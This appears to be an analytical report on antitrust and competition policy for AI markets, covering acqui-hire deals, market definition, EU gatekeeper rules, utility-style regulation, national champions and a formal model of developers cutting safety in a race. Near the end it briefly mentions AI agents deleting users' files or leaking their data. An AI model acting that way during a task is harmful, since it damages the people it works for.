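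In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders of Inflection, a chatbot start-up, and most of its staff. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's technology. Inflection remained an independent company, and its investors got their money back without selling any shares to Microsoft.

US law requires companies to notify the government of large purchases of shares or assets, starting at a little over $130 million in 2026, and to wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. Hiring people does not count as such a purchase. An exclusive licence can, but a non-exclusive one generally does not, because the seller can still use the technology and license it to others. A company can therefore hire a start-up's most valuable people and license its technology without telling the antitrust agencies in advance.

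The deal could still be illegal, because Section 7 of the Clayton Act also covers acquisitions too small or unusual to require notice, and the agencies could argue that a team and its know-how are assets. But they might first learn of the deal from the news, after the staff had moved, and no court could order engineers to return to their old employer. The companies may also have ordinary reasons for the structure, such as a buyer wanting the researchers but not the start-up's product, debts or lawsuits.

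The CMA treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger because the staff, their knowledge and the licence together formed a business. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few British users. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but it was too small for automatic EU review. Seven member states asked the Commission to take the case, then withdrew their requests after the EU's top court ruled in September 2024 that countries could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves.

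A later deal involved far more money and a much stronger incumbent. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models, and Groq's founder, president and other employees moved to Nvidia. Nvidia reportedly paid about $20 billion. Groq kept its cloud business and can license its designs to others, but it will struggle to improve them without the people who created them. The following month Ferguson said the FTC would look at such deals.

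Even if the agencies reviewed the deal, market shares would be a poor measure of the harm. If Nvidia had 90 per cent of a market and Groq had 0.1 per cent, a merger would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by only 2 × 90 × 0.1 = 18 points, far below the 100 needed for a presumption of illegality. The agencies would have to show that Groq was likely to become a serious competitor. The $20 billion price could support that argument, because few companies would pay so much for a rival with no prospects. Nvidia could reply that it paid for technology that will improve its own chips. An incumbent that can already make such deals without advance review needs enforcers to leave the practice alone, but it does not need Congress to relax merger law.

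### Defining a market that keeps changing

Generative AI was almost absent from the market when the search case began, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. By 2025 the judge saw chatbots and search engines as overlapping but different products. People still used Google to find a particular website or to shop, and used chatbots for tasks search engines could not do, such as writing.

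ChatGPT looks dominant if chatbots are a market of their own. OpenAI calculated that it had about 85 per cent of the US chatbot market in December 2024. Google's estimates for March 2025 were lower:

| Chatbot | Daily queries |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion |
| Meta AI | 200 million |
| Gemini | 140 million |
| Grok | 75 million |
| DeepSeek | 50 million |
| Perplexity | 30 million |

ChatGPT has 71 per cent of this total, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 5,250. Google also said that year that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day. If those searches belong in the same market, ChatGPT's share falls to about 8 per cent. Neither share would be a safe guide to late 2026, because Gemini has grown since then.

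An antitrust case can fail because the market changes before the court rules. In 2020 the FTC sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, claiming that Meta had monopolized social networks for keeping up with friends and family. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling. He found that it was not, because people spent much of their time on TikTok and YouTube, which competed with Meta's apps. A slow case against an AI developer could fail the same way, even if the developer had broken the law when the case began.

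Plaintiffs can rely less on market boundaries if they have direct evidence of market power. In the search case, Google raised advertising prices without considering what Bing charged, and lost few advertisers. Similar evidence against an AI developer might be internal messages showing that it cut usage limits or delayed a better model because it expected no customers to leave.

### Proving harm while prices fall

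The evidence in the Google search case favoured the plaintiffs. Google had raised the price of text advertisements in steps of 5 to 15 per cent, small enough for advertisers to mistake them for normal fluctuations, and no serious new competitor had appeared in more than a decade. AI markets look very different, because several new developers have reached the frontier and the price of a given level of ability has fallen sharply.

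Customers can be overcharged even when prices are falling. Suppose the price of a million tokens drops from $10 to $4 in a year, but would have dropped to $3 if a cloud company had not restricted a rival's supply of computing power. Customers have lost $1 per million tokens even though they pay 60 per cent less than before. To prove that loss, they would have to show what the price would have been without the restriction, and experts could disagree about chip supplies, research progress and customers' needs. The ChatGPT subscribers' theory had this difficulty because the service they were complaining about kept getting better.

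Harm to quality or choice may be easier to prove. People who lost access to ChatGPT in WhatsApp had fewer options, whatever happened to prices. Plaintiffs can also compare places or periods with different rules. If rival assistants gained users where a regulator kept WhatsApp open to them and lost users where it did not, that would be good evidence of the ban's effect.

### Acting before a lead becomes permanent

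US law allows action before a firm has a monopoly, because section 2 of the Sherman Act also forbids attempts to monopolize. A plaintiff must show anticompetitive conduct, an intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability of success. That probability is hard to prove when the leading model changes every few months. Courts can also issue preliminary injunctions, but only if the plaintiff is likely to win, so the plaintiff needs much of the same evidence early in the case.

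The judge in the search case could protect AI rivals without finding that Google had power over the AI market, because he had already ruled that it had illegally monopolized search. US courts do not impose this kind of preventive order on a company with no such finding against it. OpenAI could therefore sign an exclusive deal of the kind Google can no longer make, at least until someone proved in court that the deal was illegal.

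The European Commission can act sooner because it may issue a temporary order if a company appears to have broken competition law and waiting could cause serious and irreparable harm. In the WhatsApp case, it ordered access about six months after opening an investigation, while the US search case took almost five years to reach a decision on remedies. Acting early makes a mistaken order more likely, and if the Commission eventually clears Meta, the company will have carried its rivals' messages free of charge for up to three years. But had the Commission waited, some of those rivals might have left the market before they could benefit from a ruling against Meta.

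## What should competition policy do if AI markets favour a few winners?

Whether competition authorities should act early or wait depends on how long leads in AI last. Nobody knows that yet, so the choice of policy also depends on how much harm a wrong assumption about the market would do.

Suppose an American developer has 70 per cent of frontier model sales, and its best model is six months ahead of its nearest rival's. It reached this position by doing better research. It sells access to its model to other software companies and also sells an assistant that competes with theirs. The table shows what four policies would do about this firm.

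| Policy | Assumption | Effect on the firm | Cost if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and enforce existing law | Rivals can catch up if the leader obeys the law | None until it breaks the law | The firm may be impossible to dislodge by the time a court rules |
| Keep the market contestable in advance | Switching costs and closed systems protect leaders | It must let customers move their data and connect rival products | Compliance costs for little extra competition |
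| Regulate frontier AI like a utility | A few firms will stay dominant | It must serve competitors on equal terms, perhaps at a regulated price | Less investment, and protection for a firm that rivals would have overtaken |
| Accept a national champion | Size decides the contest with China | It can buy rivals and may get chips first | A lasting monopoly with no gain in security |

### Wait and enforce existing law

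In *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, Schrepel and Pentland (2023) argue for an "innovation first" principle, under which governments restrict innovation only to address existing, documented risks. They think learning from users could make one developer dominant, but that the benefits would shrink as it grew, so smaller developers could reach similar quality. In a talk summary published by CWI, a Dutch research institute, Schrepel predicts that the market will probably narrow to a couple of models. He thinks policymakers have a better chance of keeping a few large firms competing than of creating a market with many small ones.

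Under this policy, the authorities would leave the firm's 70 per cent share alone but would sue if it paid phone makers to block rival assistants. Schrepel and Pentland want severe punishment for conduct that cuts competitors off from users or makes models less compatible, because such conduct also deprives competitors of the feedback they need to improve.

Schrepel and Pentland would also relax antitrust law for some challengers. The EU rules they describe exempt joint research by competitors only if the partners have no more than 25 per cent of the market and at least three comparable research efforts compete with theirs. They would drop both conditions for "open source and open access" companies. This carries a risk, because they count OpenAI as open access on the grounds that outsiders can use its models through a programming interface. Read literally, their proposal would let the leading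 closed developers form alliances too.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue against waiting to regulate AI. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that governments know too little to regulate a new technology well, but by the time they know enough, the industry is powerful enough to resist.

They also doubt that plaintiffs could win the necessary cases in US courts. Suppose the firm loses $2 billion by selling below cost until a rival gives up. A plaintiff would have to show that the firm was likely to earn the money back, which is hard to predict when models and prices change every few months. Or suppose the firm charges a start-up $8 to use its model for a task and sells its own assistant's work on the same task for $7. The start-up cannot make a profit, but in 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim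 against AT&T because the company had no duty to sell to its competitors. A start-up may also be afraid to sue the supplier of its model.

Slow enforcement is another problem. The Google search case took almost five years to reach a decision on remedies, about ten times as long as the AI firm's six-month lead.

### Keep the market contestable in advance

A contestable market is one that newcomers can enter easily enough to discipline the firms already in it. Vipra and Korinek want antitrust authorities to keep the frontier AI market contestable while other regulators set standards for safety and quality. One tool is data portability. Telephone regulators made companies let departing customers keep their numbers, so people could switch without having to give all their contacts a new one. Regulators could similarly require AI developers to let customers take their assistant's memory, saved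 prompts and documents to a competitor. Interoperability rules would require developers to connect their products to those of rivals, and fair-access rules would stop cloud companies from reserving scarce chips for their own models.

Portability would reduce the firm's market share more than its lead in model quality. Suppose that, of its 70 per cent share, 50 points come from customers who think its model is the best and 20 from customers who would leave if switching were easy. Portability could cut its share to 50 per cent, but no further until a rival's model caught up. The firm could then lose customers much faster than it would have without portability.

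The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the EU's main law of this kind. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose services connect businesses with their customers. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains the usual test. The company must have had annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the most recent year. Its service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. A gatekeeper that breaks the rules faces fines of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

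The EU's Digital Markets Act now covers two cloud services, but the European Commission has not extended it to AI assistants as a separate category. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, lists 23 designated services, none of them a cloud service or an AI assistant. On 8 December the Commission added Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which have six months to comply, but not Google's cloud. The Commission said in April that it would assess whether some AI services qualify as virtual assistants. It had designated no virtual assistant by mid-September, and its December decisions concern only cloud computing.

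AI can still fall under the DMA when it is part of a service that the act already covers, such as Google Search. In January 2026 the Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must open Android to rival AI services and share search data. The law firm Slaughter and May described the outcome of these proceedings as an early indicator of how well the act can deal with AI.

ChatGPT was designated in August 2026 under the Digital Services Act, not the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The designation requires risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for ChatGPT's search function, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). It does not require OpenAI to help customers switch. OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of the search function, so ChatGPT could probably pass the DMA's test for monthly users, but it would also have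 to meet the DMA's other tests.

The DMA had not covered the cloud companies because they sell mostly to businesses, which makes individual users hard to count, so the Commission investigated their market position directly. Kirkwood gives global market shares of 28 per cent for Amazon, 21 for Microsoft and 14 for Google. These add only 1,421 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, so the market may fall below the American threshold of 1,800 for high concentration. In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the Commission relied more on Amazon and Microsoft's nearly two decades of market leadership and on proprietary features that make switching difficult.

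Designation may change less than the announcement suggests. Amazon and Microsoft must provide continuous data portability and let customers switch between software offered through their clouds, but Kirkwood notes that lawmakers wrote few of the act's other duties with cloud computing in mind. In The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026), EU competition chief Teresa Ribera says the act's interoperability rules do not yet apply to clouds. The Commission is considering extending them so that customers can use several clouds at once.

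The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants the Commission to designate dominant AI assistants immediately and consider a new category for the models themselves. In *EU's Cloud "Gatekeeper" Designation Is Another Overreach Under the DMA* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to designating clouds because businesses do not rely on them to reach European consumers. If the Commission has evidence of harm, the Chamber wants it to bring ordinary cases under Article 102. The objection has some merit as a reading of the act's purpose, but a business that cannot leave its cloud is locked in whether or not it sells to consumers.

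In its April review, the Commission reported that browsers competing with the gatekeepers' own gained users after phones began offering a choice of browser, and that more than 40 companies had built on the new data portability tools. These signs are encouraging, though the Commission was assessing its own law. It declined to require social networks to be interoperable, partly because the work was complex and a study found limited demand. The same could happen with AI assistants if most people don't want to move their data.

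The DMA is also slow compared with the pace of change in AI markets. A firm that reached a 70 per cent share only last year might not meet the three-year test, so the Commission would have to investigate. For the two cloud services, the investigation took more than a year, and compliance will take another six months. But lawmakers can set rules before one firm wins, and repeal them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

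### Regulate frontier AI like a utility

Narechania and Sitaraman think the AI industry's structure is stable enough to regulate, even though the technology is changing quickly. They borrow from the laws that govern railways, telephone networks and power companies.

The strictest tool is structural separation, which bars a company from certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, because a railway might otherwise favour its own freight. If the government separated cloud computing from AI models, Google could not own both its cloud business and Gemini. Such a rule is easy to enforce because officials only need to check whether a company owns the forbidden business.

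A non-discrimination rule would let Google keep both but require its cloud to treat Anthropic the same way as Gemini. Equal prices might not achieve equal treatment. Suppose an hour of computing costs Google $4 to supply and its cloud charges every developer $10. Gemini would pay the same $10 as Anthropic, but $6 of Gemini's payment would stay within Google as profit. Google could then sell Gemini's services for less than Anthropic could afford to charge and still comply with the rule. Regulators might therefore have to limit the cloud's price as well.

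Take the earlier example of a model that costs $5 billion to train and $2 per million tokens to run, and sells 5 billion units of a million tokens. If the regulator lets the company recover its training cost plus a 10 per cent return, the price is

$2 + ($5 billion × 1.1) / 5 billion = $3.10.

If the company spends $10 billion on training, the same formula allows $4.20. The regulator would have to decide whether the extra research was worth paying for. If the regulator was too generous, the company could waste money at customers' expense, and if it was too strict, the company might not build the next model.

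Under these rules, the firm in the scenario could keep its 70 per cent share, but it would have to rent its model to rival assistant makers on the same terms its own assistant gets. Customers would gain from competition between assistants even if no competitor built a model as good.

The evidence supports this policy more strongly for cloud computing than for models. Leadership in models has changed repeatedly, while Amazon and Microsoft have led the cloud market for nearly twenty years. Narechania and Sitaraman warned that open-source models might quickly fall behind those of integrated companies. But by Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind in December 2026. A price cap on models could therefore do more harm than good while open-weight models still limit what the leaders can charge.

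Separation could also reduce investment. Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped fund Anthropic and OpenAI partly because the developers would buy computing power from them. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that combining chips and clouds may have benefits, and would not necessarily separate them. They also propose that the government offer computing power, which would give developers another supplier without breaking up any company.

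If rivals could easily overtake a regulated leader, the regulator might protect it. A regulator who sets prices to cover a company's costs has some reason to keep customers from switching to a newcomer, because the remaining customers would have to cover those costs. AT&T's long monopoly shows how comfortable a company can become under regulation.

### Accept national champions

A national champion is a company that a government supports or shields from competition because it wants a strong domestic firm in a world market. A government with this policy might drop antitrust cases against the leading AI developer, let it buy rivals, or give it first claim on scarce chips.

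In 2021, twelve former US national security officials, including Leon Panetta and Dan Coats, asked Congress to delay bills that would have restricted the largest technology companies, warning that the bills could help China. Politico reported that all twelve had ties to the industry, which is a reason to examine their argument carefully, though it does not refute it. HPE also made a security argument for buying Juniper, and the Justice Department made one in support of Qualcomm.

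Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes how the release of DeepSeek's model, which some people called a "Sputnik moment", intensified the contest with China. The Open Markets Institute cites an executive order on American leadership in AI as evidence that the US government wants to dominate the world market. But several competing American companies could dominate it together, so that goal does not by itself require a national champion.

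The case for letting AI companies merge depends on how much size helps. Three companies with 100,000 chips each can train three models, while a merged company could use all 300,000 chips to train one. But competitors also try different ideas. If each has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding the next big improvement, the chance that at least one will is 87.5 per cent. A merged company that backed a single approach would need its extra computing power to raise its chance above 87.5 per cent. It could run three research teams instead, but it would then lose much of the advantage of pooling its chips.

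Experience so far does not favour concentration. American developers reached the frontier while competing with one another. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai all develop their own models. DeepSeek's success with limited resources suggests that a country can compete without concentrating its resources in one company.

If the firm in the scenario, with 70 per cent of the market, bought a rival with 20 per cent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would rise by 2 × 70 × 20 = 2,800 points. American customers would have few alternatives, and the government would depend on one company for an important technology.

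A government can strengthen its AI industry without choosing a winner. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 committed $52.7 billion to American semiconductor programmes. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that subsidies can entrench leaders or help smaller challengers, depending on who receives them.

### Choose mistakes that can be undone

A simple calculation shows why the cost of each mistake matters as much as the forecast. Suppose waiting costs the public 100 if the market becomes a monopoly, and early rules that would prevent this cost 20 if the market would have stayed competitive anyway. If the chance of monopoly is p, early rules are worthwhile when

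100p > 20(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 17 per cent. If the rules would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold rises to about 29 per cent. A government could therefore reasonably act early even if it thought a monopoly was unlikely, provided the rules were cheap and fairly effective.

A portability requirement is the best candidate for a new rule, because a mistaken one would mainly create some unnecessary engineering work and paperwork. Equal access to cloud computing is next, since the leading clouds have kept their positions for so long. Price controls on models could do much more damage if regulators set them badly, so ordinary enforcement makes more sense for now. Allowing a merger between leading developers would be the hardest mistake to correct.

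Schrepel and Pentland suggest making rules less dependent on forecasts by having governments publish in advance what they will measure and which results will make a rule stricter or looser. For example, a firm that had held more than 60 per cent of the market for two years might have to offer equal access until its share fell below 40 per cent. The firm in the scenario and its rivals' investors would know what to expect. The firm might hold its share at 59 per cent to avoid the rule, but that would leave some customers for its competitors.

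### Does more competition make AI less safe?

Competition could also harm the public, because developers who fear losing a race may neglect safety. A policy that helps rivals catch up could make this worse. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so cutting safety makes a team faster. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

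A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se to it. But it also has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, in which case it faces an extra risk of ε. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss, so

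se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. More teams mean less safety because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to face the risk it has created. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1.5 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% |
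| Every team's capability | 52% | 75% |

A team that knows it is slightly behind a rival can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead, and the leader then has to respond. Requiring developers to publish more about their progress could therefore increase the safety risk, although published safety results could also help them trust one another.

More teams do not always raise the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does, only weak teams cut corners. Adding teams then makes the winner more likely to be strong. When μ is 5 and e is 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

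In the model, a smaller lead also makes disaster more likely. If all capabilities are public and e is 1, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead. If the scenario's six-month lead is worth 0.6 on the model's scale, the firm chooses a safety level of 0.6, leaving a 40 per cent chance of disaster. A policy that halves the lead would raise that chance to 70 per cent. Portability would not directly shrink the lead, but it could intensify the race by helping a slightly better model win customers faster.

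These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with a single prize, whereas real developers release many AI models and can learn from smaller accidents. It also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, but some safety work helps companies sell their products, because customers want AI agents that do not delete their files or leak their data. The more customers care about this, the less competition has to reduce safety.

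Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by merging teams or by making them less hostile to one another. In their model, with five teams and full information, halving hostility (e) from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 75 to 54 per cent without any merger. Two national champions with an e of 1 would face almost the same chance, 52 per cent. A government that merged its developers to compete with China would therefore gain little safety if it also made the contest more hostile.

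A single dominant firm would create dangers that the model leaves out. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that it would have great influence over politics and public information, and that its failure could disrupt the whole economy. Kirkwood describes a Microsoft outage in November 2026 that affected hospitals, schools and police forces. If most of a country's hospitals relied on the same AI model, one hidden flaw could affect them all at once. Customers would have no alternative if the firm became careless, and the government might hesitate to shut down a model that so many services depended on.

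Safety regulation can keep several companies competing without a dangerous race. Suppose the law requires a safety level of at least 0.9 from every team. The chance of disaster is then at most 10 per cent, however many teams compete. If a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, a leader with a capability of 0.8 and a rival with 0.6 would score −0.1 and −0.3 at the legal minimum. The more capable team would still win, and the companies would need no private agreement on safety.

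The regulator would have to measure safety, which is much harder for a frontier model than for a car, and apply its rule to every serious competitor. In the model, a foreign team with a capability of 0.5 could ignore the rule, choose a safety level of 0.2 and win with a score of 0.3, leaving an 80 per cent chance of disaster. A national safety rule of 0.9 is secure only if the regulated leader's capability exceeds every unregulated team's by more than 0.9. With a smaller lead, the government would need an agreement with other countries or some other way to slow their developers.
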